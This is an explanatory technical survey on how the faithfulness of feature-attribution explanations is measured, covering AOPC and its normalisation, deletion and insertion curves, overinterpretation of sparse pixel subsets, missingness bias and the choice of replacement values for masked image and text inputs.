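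Post-hoc accuracy measures agreement with the classifier's original prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. For example, Chen and colleagues show a negative review that the classifier labeled positive. A faithful selection should make the classifier label it positive again. Scoring against the true label would count this as an error and reward a selection that changed the prediction to negative. Accuracy on true labels is useful for testing whether the selected features are enough to do the task.

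Chen and colleagues also showed the ten words to people, who inferred the classifier's label for 84.4 percent of reviews. This is evidence that the words are readable and express an opinion, but it can't show that the classifier relied on them, since people would also infer the right label from opinion words the classifier ignored.

A label test detects a change only if it crosses the decision boundary. With a cut-off of 0.5, it detects a fall in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 but misses a fall from 0.95 to 0.55. Probability tests avoid this problem, but their results depend on how confident the classifier tends to be. If a classifier gives nearly every input a probability close to 1, the probability may barely change until the label is about to flip.

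*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) describes two common label tests. One checks whether removing the top-scored feature changes the label. It fails on redundant inputs such as "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where removing any single word leaves the label unchanged. It also fails on the bird photograph, where every possible explanation gets 0. The other test removes features in order of their scores and records the share removed when the label changes. With a bird threshold of 0.8, the label changes after two of the six regions are removed if the order starts with the head and wing, and after three if it starts with the wing, tail and head.

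### Masking features in order

Tests that use the whole ranking don't require choosing a single selection size. For images, the idea goes back to pixel flipping, in which Bach and colleagues changed pixels in order of their scores and tracked the classifier's output. Samek and colleagues did the same with ranked regions, and DeYoung and colleagues adapted Samek's version for text.

Let $S_k$ be the $k$ highest-ranked features. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average fall in probability across all the removal steps:

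$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \bigl[f(x) - f(x_{\bar{S}_k})\bigr].$$

A higher score is better if the ranking starts with the most important features. Some papers, including Zhou and Shah's, also count the untouched input as a step, which makes every score slightly lower.

For images, researchers more often report deletion and insertion curves. The deletion curve plots the probability $f(x_{\bar{S}_k})$ as researchers remove features in ranked order. The insertion curve plots $f(x_{S_k})$ as they add features in the same order to a fully masked image. A good ranking gives a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

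One ranking of the bird photograph's parts is head, wing, tail, sky, branch, border. Another is wing, tail, head, sky, branch, border.

| Regions removed or added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head first, deletion | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Head first, insertion | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
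| Wing first, deletion | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Wing first, insertion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

Both rankings begin with a valid reason, and the classifier treats the two reasons identically. But the ranking that starts with the wing scores worse on both tests because its reason takes two regions to complete. So the areas measure faithfulness but also favor short reasons. A reader may well prefer the shorter reason, but the other ranking's lower score isn't evidence that it misdescribes the classifier.

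The deletion curve can also mislead if we read it step by step. When we remove the head first, the probability stays at 0.95, then collapses when we remove the wing. The collapse comes at that step because the wing is the first region we remove from the remaining reason, not because the wing is especially important.

The areas in the table come from joining the points with straight lines. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the probabilities from step 1 to the last step. For the head-first deletion curve, this would give 0.22 instead of 0.29. The difference is negligible with thousands of pixels but can be large for short texts.

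### AOPC limits and normalised AOPC

It seems natural to use AOPC to find out which of two classifiers has more faithful explanations. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that this comparison can go badly wrong, because the range of possible scores depends on the classifier. They give four small models with inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$, each of which outputs 1 when all four features are present and 0 when none are. Trying every order of removal gives these limits:

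| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

For the two linear models, the weights are the correct explanation. When features are removed in order of weight, the top model loses a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The model below it puts most of its weight on one feature, so it loses 0.7 when that feature is removed first, and its average is 0.90. Both explanations are correct, so the scores differ only because one model spreads its weight more widely across features. Edin and colleagues argue that entropy should measure this spread separately.

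The "or" and "and" models show the effect of redundancy. In the "or" model, each feature has a substitute, so the output falls late in the removal process. In the "and" model, removing either member of a pair eliminates the pair's contribution. Even the worst possible ranking for the "and" model scores 0.65, higher than the score of the best possible ranking for the "or" model.

The proposed correction rescales each score by the limits for the same classifier and the same input:

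$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

A ranking that removes the most damaging features as early as possible now gets 1 for every model, and the worst ranking gets 0. Edin and colleagues measure sufficiency by applying AOPC to the reversed ranking, in which case 0 is the best score.

Finding the exact limits means testing every order, and a 12-word text has 479 million. Edin and colleagues therefore also use beam search, which builds the orders one feature at a time and keeps only the best few partial orders at each step. Keeping five was usually enough, but a dataset of news articles required 1,000. Even with five, a 132-word review would take tens of thousands of classifier runs.

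The limits also differ widely for real networks. On the same dataset, one language model's upper limit averaged 0.3 and another's averaged 0.8, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Normalising the scores changed which models ranked as more faithful. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared raw scores across models, and whose conclusions need rechecking.

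The preference for short reasons remains after normalising. For the bird classifier, the AOPC limits are 0.16 and 0.74. The normalised score is 0.99 for the ranking that starts with the head and 0.74 for the one that starts with the wing and tail. Normalising makes classifiers more comparable, but it doesn't change the order of explanations for a single input.

### Almost perfect scores from 5 percent of the pixels

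A selection can pass a sufficiency test and still look like noise. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter and colleagues tested convolutional networks, then the standard image classifiers. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as ships, birds and aeroplanes. They ranked the pixels of each photograph using the backward search from their SIS algorithm, kept the top 5 percent (about 51 of 1,024), and set the rest to zero.

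The table shows percent accuracy on true labels. The first three result columns are for networks trained on full photographs, and the last two are for new networks trained on masked photographs.

| Network | Full photographs | Selected 5% | Random 5% | Retrained on selected 5% | Retrained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
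| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

The original networks were almost as accurate with the selected pixels as with whole photographs. They were slightly more confident on average, so the mean sufficiency gap was negative. Their accuracy fell to chance with the same number of random pixels, which shows that the ranking picked out pixels that affect the output.

People had difficulty recognizing images from these pixels. Four participants looked at 100 photographs that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99 percent confidence. When 5 percent of the pixels were visible, they named the right class 19 percent of the time. This rose to 40 percent when 30 percent of the pixels were visible and 68 percent when half were. People reach about 94 percent on unmasked photographs. The participants had no practice images, but the original networks had not seen masked images in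 training either.

Carter and colleagues call this behaviour overinterpretation, meaning that the networks classify images with high confidence from patterns that mean nothing to people. They conclude that networks can base their decisions on such patterns. The experiments show that the selected pixels are sufficient for the classification when the rest of the image is masked, but they give much weaker evidence that the networks rely on those pixels in an ordinary photograph.

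These results call for caution because the selections hardly worked for other networks. A ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8 percent accuracy. On the same subsets, another ResNet18 trained in the same way from a different random start reached only 25.8 percent, ResNet20 reached 29.2 percent and VGG16 reached 27.5 percent. The search had found patterns that suited one network. The location of the pixels was also partly accidental. ResNet20's subsets clustered along the bottom edge of the photographs, but they moved towards the centre when Carter and colleagues broke ties at random.

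Networks retrained on only the selected pixels reached 92 to 95 percent accuracy, even when a different type of network had chosen the pixels. Carter and colleagues take this as proof that the pixels contain real patterns in the data. However, the retrained networks' accuracy was close to what the choosing network got on full photographs. ResNet20 reached 94.9 percent on ResNet18's subsets, above its own 92.5 percent on full photographs. ResNet18 gets 95.2 percent on full photographs but reached only 92.5 percent on ResNet20's subsets. We would expect this if the choice of pixels revealed the choosing network's prediction, which is a form of label leakage.

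On ImageNet's larger photographs, results varied more between networks. With only the selected 10 percent of pixels, Inception v3's accuracy fell from 77.2 to 73.9 percent and ResNet50's from 76.1 to 45.1 percent. New networks trained on the selected pixels reached 71.4 and 65.7 percent. But training on a random 10 percent gave 64.5 and 55.7 percent, so most of the accuracy after retraining did not depend on which pixels were selected.

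All these figures come from old networks. Carter and colleagues also tried a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and showed one image in which a sparse and apparently meaningless subset was enough. We can't tell from one example how often this happens in transformers or how that compares with convolutional networks.

### Explanations that optimise the score

The search for the 5 percent subsets chose pixels by their effect on the classifier's output, which the sufficiency test also measures. Other scores can guide a search in the same way. For example, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) searches for the selections with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness, averaged over several sizes.

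Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who accepts such a score as a measure of quality would use an explanation method that doesn't optimise it. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on the order of the features, and each is a sum over steps, so beam search can search for the best order directly. Zhou and Shah did this for a RoBERTa language model that classifies short film reviews as positive or negative. They maximised comprehensiveness minus the sufficiency gap, both averaged over all selection sizes.

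| Scores from | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Removing each word alone | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Beam search did best on both scores, as expected. LIME closed about 90 percent of the gap between random scores and the best order found. Like the tests, LIME masks words, which may partly explain its good results here and on ERASER.

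Searching for explanations with high scores could exploit flaws in the test. Zhou and Shah report that the optimised explanations also did well on average on other measures, were competitive on tests with a known answer, and showed no strong sign of exploiting the classifier. This is encouraging, but the case study covers only one classifier and one dataset of short reviews.

Testing a classifier whose workings we know shows that insertion and deletion areas can favor a misleading order. For the bird photograph, we can score all 720 orders by the difference between the two areas. The best orders start with the head, then the wing or tail, then the sky, and the order of the last three regions doesn't affect the score. One of them is head, wing, sky, branch, border, tail, which puts the tail behind two regions that the classifier ignores. Its deletion area is 0.28 and its insertion area is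 0.86, slightly better than the 0.29 and 0.85 of the order that keeps the wing and tail together.

Some scores have an even simpler optimum. One published test removes each feature alone and checks whether the explanation gives larger values to features whose removal lowers the probability more. Zhou and Shah point out that an explanation that uses these drops in probability as its values will always get a perfect correlation. For the bird photograph, this explanation gives the sky 0.05 and everything else 0, so it gets a perfect result but misses all three regions that make up the main reasons.

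Schinagl and colleagues apply direct optimisation to vision transformers. Their method, AHA, trains a separate network to produce maps with low deletion and high insertion areas. Ordinary training can't handle sorting pixels, because a tiny change in a score either leaves the order unchanged or changes it abruptly, so AHA uses a smooth approximation of sorting during training. The trained network can explain a new image in a single run, or refine the map with a few more training steps on that image.

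The table shows results for one transformer on ImageNet, averaged over black, grey and blurred replacements for the masked pixels. The average drop comes from a different test, which multiplies the image by the map and measures the percentage fall in the predicted class's probability. TIS and MDA are earlier methods for transformers, and MDA also optimises deletion and insertion for each image separately.

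| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Average drop | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.14 | 0.61 | 15.9% | 0.02 |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.12 | 0.65 | 12.5% | 0.55 |
| TIS | 0.14 | 0.64 | 11.2% | 1.17 |
| MDA | 0.16 | 0.61 | 48.7% | 13.65 |

The refined version of AHA has the best deletion and insertion scores, but TIS has a smaller average drop. MDA does much worse on the average drop than on the scores it was designed to optimise, so optimising for one test can greatly worsen results on another. This does not always happen. On a second transformer, which uses larger patches, refined AHA also has the smallest average drop.

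Schinagl and colleagues expected training on individual pixels to exploit weaknesses of the particular classifier, so they mask whole grid squares during training, randomly change the grid's size and position, and penalise isolated peaks in the map. These precautions improve the explanations in ways that good deletion and insertion areas alone would not require. Schinagl and colleagues also acknowledge that both areas are indirect measures of quality and depend on what replaces the masked pixels.

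Developers can also adapt the classifier to the test. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a "meta-algorithm" to classifiers from ERASER. On reports of medical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention weights from 0.13 to 0.61 and of random scores from 0.05 to 0.65. F1, a measure of predictive performance, did not change. Random scores can't have become faithful, so the gain must come from how the classifier treats masked text. For example, it could detect masked inputs and change its answers only for those.

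If a developer has optimised an explanation or a classifier for a score, a high score mainly shows that the optimisation worked. Evidence of faithfulness then has to come from tests that the developer did not use in the optimisation. Zhou and Shah suggest measuring whether explanations help people with a practical task, but an explanation can be useful without being faithful.

### Testing explanations of generated answers

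Vision-language models answer questions about images in free text, so there is no single class probability to track. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, adapt deletion and insertion by measuring how likely the model's original response remains. If $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ are the tokens of that response and $X^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ masking steps, the score is

$$f_k = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid X^{(k)}, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\Bigr).$$

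This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to each token of the response. It replaces $f$ in the deletion and insertion curves. The response includes the model's written reasoning and its final answer.

Yuan and colleagues compared their own method, VTRACE, with seven others on the model Qwen3-VL-8B. In one version of the test, they masked only image patches, and in another they ranked and masked image patches and words from the question together. The table has the results for MMStar, a set of questions that require looking at the image.

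| Method | Image only: insertion | Image only: deletion | Image and text: insertion | Image and text: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | 0.600 | 0.352 | 0.581 | 0.180 |
| AttnLRP | 0.563 | 0.384 | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| FlashTrace | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.554 | 0.204 |
| ReAGent | 0.505 | 0.458 | 0.371 | 0.325 |

VTRACE partly tunes its scores to this kind of test. It measures how much less likely the response becomes when all the image patches or all the words of the question are masked, and uses the result to balance patch scores against word scores. This may help it when the test ranks patches and words together. But the adjustment doesn't change the order of the image patches, so it can't explain VTRACE's lead in the image-only test. That lead is therefore better evidence for the method.

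The likelihood score also has the problem of redundant evidence, because the model predicts each token of the response using the earlier tokens as well as the image. If the response begins by describing the badge on an officer's cap, the model may be able to predict later tokens from that description even after the cap is removed from the image. The description then substitutes for the cap, as the wing and tail do for the missing head, and a correctly identified image patch can appear unimportant.

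## What to put in place of the masked parts

If we cover a bird's head with a grey patch and the probability of "bird" falls, the classifier may have lost information it was using, or it may be reacting to the patch itself, because its training photographs contained no grey patches. Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and the deletion and insertion curves all count the whole change as an effect of the missing information.

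Suppose a grey patch lowers the bird classifier's output by 0.1, on top of any effect from hiding the region beneath it. Masking the border, which the classifier doesn't use, then lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.85, so the border gets a comprehensiveness of 0.10 instead of 0. The sky gets 0.15 instead of 0.05. These scores are wrong but still in the right order, because the patch lowers the output by the same amount in both places. If a patch over the border lowered it by 0.2 instead, the border would score higher than the sky, and an incorrect explanation would get the better score.

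*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added random noise to the explanations it compared by pixel flipping, and concluded that a real classifier's output falls both because information is lost and because isolated altered pixels are strange.

### What each replacement leaves behind

| Replacement | Assumption | What the masked input then contains |
|---|---|---|
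| Zeros (black pixels, zero word vectors) | Zero means "nothing" to the classifier | Dark shapes with sharp edges |
| Average over the data | An average value is unremarkable | Flat patches of one colour |
| Blur | The evidence is in the fine detail | Coarse shapes and colours |
| Random noise | The classifier ignores texture without structure | A texture that photographs rarely have |
| Values from other inputs | Natural values are neutral | Evidence for whatever the other input showed |
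| Generated infill | The generator adds nothing relevant | Realistic content, possibly including the evidence just removed |
| Deleted tokens | The classifier can handle a shorter input | Broken sentences, or an image with missing patches |

Masked parts are often replaced with black pixels because inputs near zero have little effect on a simple model. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that this reasoning fails, leaving black as arbitrary as any other colour, if only part of the image is black or if the network adds constants to its inputs, as most do.

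Carter and colleagues chose averages over zeros in 2019 because zeros changed predictions more, which they took as a sign that zeros carry unwanted information. Averages and values sampled from the data changed predictions by about the same amount. But a change can also be small because the replacement failed to hide the information. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) gave this explanation for why filling each segment of a photograph with its own average colour changed the prediction less than using one fixed colour for all segments. The problem was worse with many small segments, since a small segment often has nearly one colour anyway. The size of the change therefore doesn't show by itself which replacement is more neutral.

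The settings for blur and noise matter just as much. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) trains an explainer for 224 by 224 pixel photographs, replacing the masked parts with zeros, noise or blur, chosen at random for each batch. Its blur averages over windows 11 pixels wide, so much larger shapes, such as a bird's outline, would remain recognisable. Mixing replacements protects the explainer from the quirks of any one of them, but not from quirks they share. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) scales its noise to each photograph's mean and standard deviation, which keeps the masked area close to the photograph's overall brightness and contrast.

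The term "histogram replacement" has been used for two different methods. *IBO* (2024) uses it for giving each masked pixel its own value, drawn from the image's distribution of intensities. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) uses it for filling a whole patch with one colour from the image.

Realistic replacements have a different problem, which is that they can add evidence for a class. A patch from another photograph may show part of a dog, which gives the classifier evidence for two classes. A generator that fills the gap to match its surroundings avoids this, but it may restore what we removed. Suppose we mask the bird's head and wing, and a neutral replacement lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.10. If a tail is still visible above a branch, a generator may well paint the rest of a bird, which brings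 the probability back to 0.95. The comprehensiveness of {head, wing} then falls from 0.85 to 0, although the classifier relies on both.

### Missingness bias in image classifiers

Jain and colleagues compared a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a small vision transformer on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For the ResNet, they blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The transformer takes each square as a token, so they deleted the tokens for the masked squares and needed no replacement.

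When half of each photograph was blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It seems to have been classifying the pattern of black squares. Its label often changed even when the least important squares were blacked out first, and once a quarter of the photograph was missing, the new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones. The transformer kept its predictions until much more of the photograph was missing, and its new labels tended to be related to the old ones. Jain and colleagues call the ResNet's behaviour missingness bias.

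This bias affects both explanations and their scores. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different masking colours, and the top-ranked regions agreed across colours barely more than random selections would. They then removed the top-ranked regions from four explanations: the ResNet's own, one from an identical network trained from a different random start, one from the transformer, and a random one. Each removal changed the ResNet's label at about the same rate, so the test did not distinguish LIME explanations from random ones. On the transformer, its own explanation did best, followed by the one from an identical transformer trained from a different random start.

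The main comparison changes the network and the removal method together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. Training also matters. Jain and colleagues trained their networks with only random cropping and flipping. Blücher and colleagues tested two ResNet-50s, and the one trained with much heavier image alterations still confidently predicted the right class when average-coloured patches covered most of the photograph. Missingness bias is therefore not inevitable in convolutional networks, and results from a ResNet trained with only cropping and flipping may overstate it for others. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows the same contrast between a ResNet-50 and transformers, but only in selected example images.

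### Replacements for text

The choice of removal method matters for text too, even though words are easier to remove than pixels. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability* (2021) compared five methods on BERT and RoBERTa, which were then standard language models for classification. Each method removed the same random 20, 50 or 80 percent of tokens, so any difference in how much accuracy fell had to come from the method.

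The two best methods were replacing each token with the special mask token that these models learn in pretraining, and setting the token's attention mask to zero so that the rest of the network never uses it. Replacing tokens with zero vectors was up to 10.5 percentage points worse than using the mask token for BERT on short film reviews. Cutting tokens out and closing the gap was up to 4.7 points worse than using the attention mask for RoBERTa on the same task.

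The most elaborate method often did worst, and was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method. It used a language model to propose words for the gaps and averaged the classifier's predictions over the proposals. One plausible reason is that fluent substitutes introduce new evidence. For example, if we remove *superb* from "The acting is superb", the language model could propose *terrible*.

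### Rankings that change with the replacement

A bad replacement would matter less if it lowered every explanation's score equally, because their ranking would not change. To test this, Blücher and colleagues ranked attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs in 40 set-ups, which combined five replacements, four patch counts and two networks. Removing the most important patches first gave 17 different rankings across the set-ups, and removing the least important first gave 23.

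The table shows how much the choice of replacement can change the ranking of explanation methods. Each cell lists the methods from best to worst. Saliency scores a pixel by how strongly a small change to it affects the output. Integrated gradients adds up such effects along a path from a blank image to the photograph. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network's layers.

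| Patches removed first | Filled from other photographs | Filled by a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients |
| Least important | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency |

A researcher could therefore present integrated gradients as the best or the worst of the three by choosing what fills the gaps.

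Blücher and colleagues compare replacements by masking random patches and averaging the probability of the original class over all amounts of masking. They treat a high average as a sign that the classifier handles the masked images reliably. The choice of replacement affected this average more than the number or shape of the patches or the choice of network did. Diffusion infill scored highest, and patches from other photographs led to a steep fall in probability. In set-ups with low averages, a random explanation outranked established methods.

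The average has a weakness, since a generator that paints the bird back in would also score very well. Blücher and colleagues offer some evidence against this worry. For a vision transformer, diffusion infill and token deletion gave similar averages and similar internal activity. Deleting tokens can't restore a missing head, so restoration was probably not the main effect in their random masks. Restoration could still be a problem when a selection covers only part of an object.

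They also propose a score that depends less on the replacement. It is the area under the curve when the least important patches are removed first (the insertion area) minus the area when the most important are removed first (the deletion area). The head-first ranking of the bird photograph therefore scores 0.85 − 0.29 = 0.56. If masking lowers the probability by an amount that depends only on how many patches are missing, both areas fall equally, so their difference stays the same. With this score, the number of different rankings fell from 17 and 23 to 7, and the remaining disagreements mostly concerned the weaker methods. The results were much more consistent, but the set-ups could still all produce the same wrong ranking.

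An explanation method may gain an unfair advantage if it masks inputs the same way the test does. In the same experiments, matching the test's infill raised the score of Shapley values, but they led even without it. When the test filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values scored 0.47 with the same infill and 0.40 with average colours, the worst mismatch tried. LRP, the best method of another kind, scored 0.35.

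### Training the classifier on masked inputs

We can train the model on masked inputs so that they are familiar, instead of looking for a neutral replacement. Counterfactual training, the version used in the 2021 study of text classifiers, adds a copy of each training text that has the same label but keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens. Accuracy on unmasked texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the replacements almost disappeared.

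The explanations' scores often got worse. For selections found by random search, comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points on a dataset of yes-or-no questions, and the sufficiency gap on sentence pairs rose from −1.5 to 15.4 points. The study's explanation is that unfamiliar inputs make it easy to find a selection that pushes the probability close to 0 or 1. If so, some of the good scores for ordinary classifiers came from their odd outputs on masked text.

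Jain and colleagues retrained their networks with half the patches removed. The removal test could then distinguish between explanations for the ResNet, and the ResNet's own explanations scored best. The transformer behaved much as before, which suggests that deleted tokens had not been a serious problem for it.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the classifier on randomly masked inputs for the evaluation, and reports that this reduces the off-distribution problem and assesses explanations better than earlier tests on several kinds of data. But the scores then come from the fine-tuned classifier. If people still use the original, they have to assume that fine-tuning did not change what the classifier relies on. The 2021 study makes the same objection to tests that run on a separate classifier built for evaluation.

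The objection no longer applies if the developer deploys the classifier that learned from masked inputs, as *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes. The paper fine-tuned RoBERTa on data that included masked texts, found no loss of performance on 16 datasets, and used a statistical test to check that masked texts were no longer off-distribution. Developers have to train the classifier this way before deploying it, so the method can't help with one already in use.

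Formby and colleagues make the mask part of the classifier. One network produces a mask for each photograph, noise fills the hidden area, and a second network classifies both the masked and the full version. The two networks train together, with penalties for wrong predictions on either version, for masks that hide too little or have ragged edges, and for differences between the second network's internal representations of the two versions. The visible area is sufficient by construction for the prediction from the masked photograph. But the prediction from the full photograph comes from a separate run, and the last penalty only encourages the two runs to work alike.

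### Deleting tokens and switching off activations

Deleting a vision transformer's tokens leaves the original classifier's weights unchanged and requires nothing in place of the masked patches. Each token carries its position, so the remaining patches keep their places in the image. The network receives fewer tokens than usual, but the retraining result suggests that it still works well. For transformers, deletion is probably the best option without retraining, although the positions of the missing patches may still reveal some information.

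Convolutional networks can't skip part of an image, because they slide small filters over a complete grid. The Activation-Deactivation method of Chanchal and colleagues, from 2025, leaves the photograph alone and switches off the parts of the network that process the masked area:

1. Run a layer of the network as usual.
2. For each position in the layer's output, calculate what share of its inputs came from visible areas.
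3. Set the position to zero if that share is at or below a threshold, which is 0 in the experiments.
4. Pass the result and the updated mask to the next layer.

If nothing is masked, the network's output is provably identical to the original output. Chanchal and colleagues note that LayerMask, an earlier method with the same aim, does not guarantee this. The weights also stay the same, so the procedure still tests the original classifier, but with a modified computation. However, the zeros inside the network are also replacement values, and the layers may never have received that pattern of activity during training.

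The method also has trouble at the edges of the mask, where a filter combines visible and hidden pixels that no threshold can separate afterwards. With scattered masks, nearly every filter may straddle an edge. The current version works only for convolutional networks and requires access to their internals.

To test the resulting selections, Chanchal and colleagues pasted each one onto 100 plain backgrounds and 100 photographs of other classes, and counted how often the network still gave the original label. Selections found by switching off activations usually kept their label on plain backgrounds more often than those found with masking values, and they also transferred better to other networks. On photographs of other classes, only about 20 percent kept their label at the strictest confidence setting.

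Size can distort such comparisons, because a larger piece of an object should be easier to recognise on any background. Chanchal and colleagues therefore dismiss the good transfer results of one version of LayerMask, whose selections were on average more than three times as large as the next largest. They describe their own selections as mostly small.

### Soft masking and the amount of text kept

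ERASER's tests keep or remove whole tokens according to a cut-off. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) introduced soft versions that disturb each token in proportion to its score. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses both kinds and describes the soft ones as more robust.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, apply soft masking to language models that generate text one token at a time. Let $\mathbf{x}_i$ be the vector that represents token $i$ inside the model, and $s_i$ its attribution score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The masked vector is

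$$\mathbf{x}_i' = e_i\,\mathbf{x}_i, \qquad e_i = 1 \text{ with probability } s_i, \text{ otherwise } 0 .$$

For comprehensiveness, the probability of keeping the token is $1 - s_i$. The test measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token move, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Write $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ for the distance when high-scoring tokens tend to stay, $\Delta_{\text{drop}}$ when they tend to go, and $\Delta_0$ when every vector is zero. Then

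$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{drop}}}{\Delta_0}.$$

Higher scores are better for both. The tests run on the original model, but in this form they don't remove the off-distribution problem. The masking is soft only when averaged over many random draws. Each draw still sets some vectors to zero and leaves the rest intact, as ordinary masking with zeros does.

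Huang and Chan found another flaw. The expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores, so a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text. These are their results for long film reviews with a Llama model, where Grad-ELLM is their own attribution method and value zeroing scores a token by the effect of blanking its representation:

| Scores from | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
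|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat every established method in the comparison, evidently because they kept about four times as many words or more.

The correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a target $\pi$:

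$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi .$$

For example, the scores 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09 keep 1.64 of four words on average. If the target is $\pi = 0.6$, then $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the square roots 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 keep 2.4 words. Like squaring a map's scores, this doesn't change the ranking of the words, and it lets methods be compared at the same average share of words kept. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

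With this control, random scores had the lowest or second-lowest average sufficiency on each of the two models tested, as they should. The comprehensiveness results were less clear. Grad-ELLM had the best average over five datasets on both models, but several established methods did no better than random scores. On one model, Grad-ELLM led only because of a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, without which attention weights and value zeroing would have averaged higher. All methods scored above 1.5 on that dataset, and a score above 1 means that partial masking changed the model's output more than blanking the whole input did.

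Controlling the amount of text kept makes the comparison fairer, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that the masked inputs may still differ from natural text. They also offer a version that fixes the model's attention weights at their values for the full text. Masking then cannot change the weights, so the test measures what the tokens contributed under the original ones. However, the model no longer runs as it normally would on the masked text.

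### Whether off-distribution behaviour is noise

Most of these remedies assume that a classifier's response to unfamiliar inputs is noise that a good test should remove. The 2021 study questions the usual argument for this. It says there is "no ambiguity" about why a single trained classifier's probability falls: replacing the features changed the prediction. Asking what would have happened if masked inputs had been familiar means asking about a different classifier with different training.

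The study still concludes that the tests need fixing, but for another reason. When people read that a word was important, they expect this to reflect what the classifier learned from its data. But the classifier's response to inputs that were not in its training data depends heavily on accidents, such as its random initial weights. Suppose a classifier learns to label single words as positive or negative. If we explain a prediction by replacing the word with a mask token, the explanation depends on the classifier's output for that token, even though the training data contained no information about it.

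Carter and colleagues' 5 percent pixel subsets support this argument, since they hardly worked for a network that differed only in its random initialization. Both networks performed about equally well on whole photographs, so whether the subsets were sufficient depended largely on the particular network.

Sometimes, though, we want to know about the strange behaviour. If dirt may cover part of a camera's lens, an engineer needs to know that the classifier will mistake the dirty image for a crossword puzzle. Retraining might be a good fix, but a test that removed the fault would hide it from the engineer. In that case the best replacement is whatever will cover the lens in practice.

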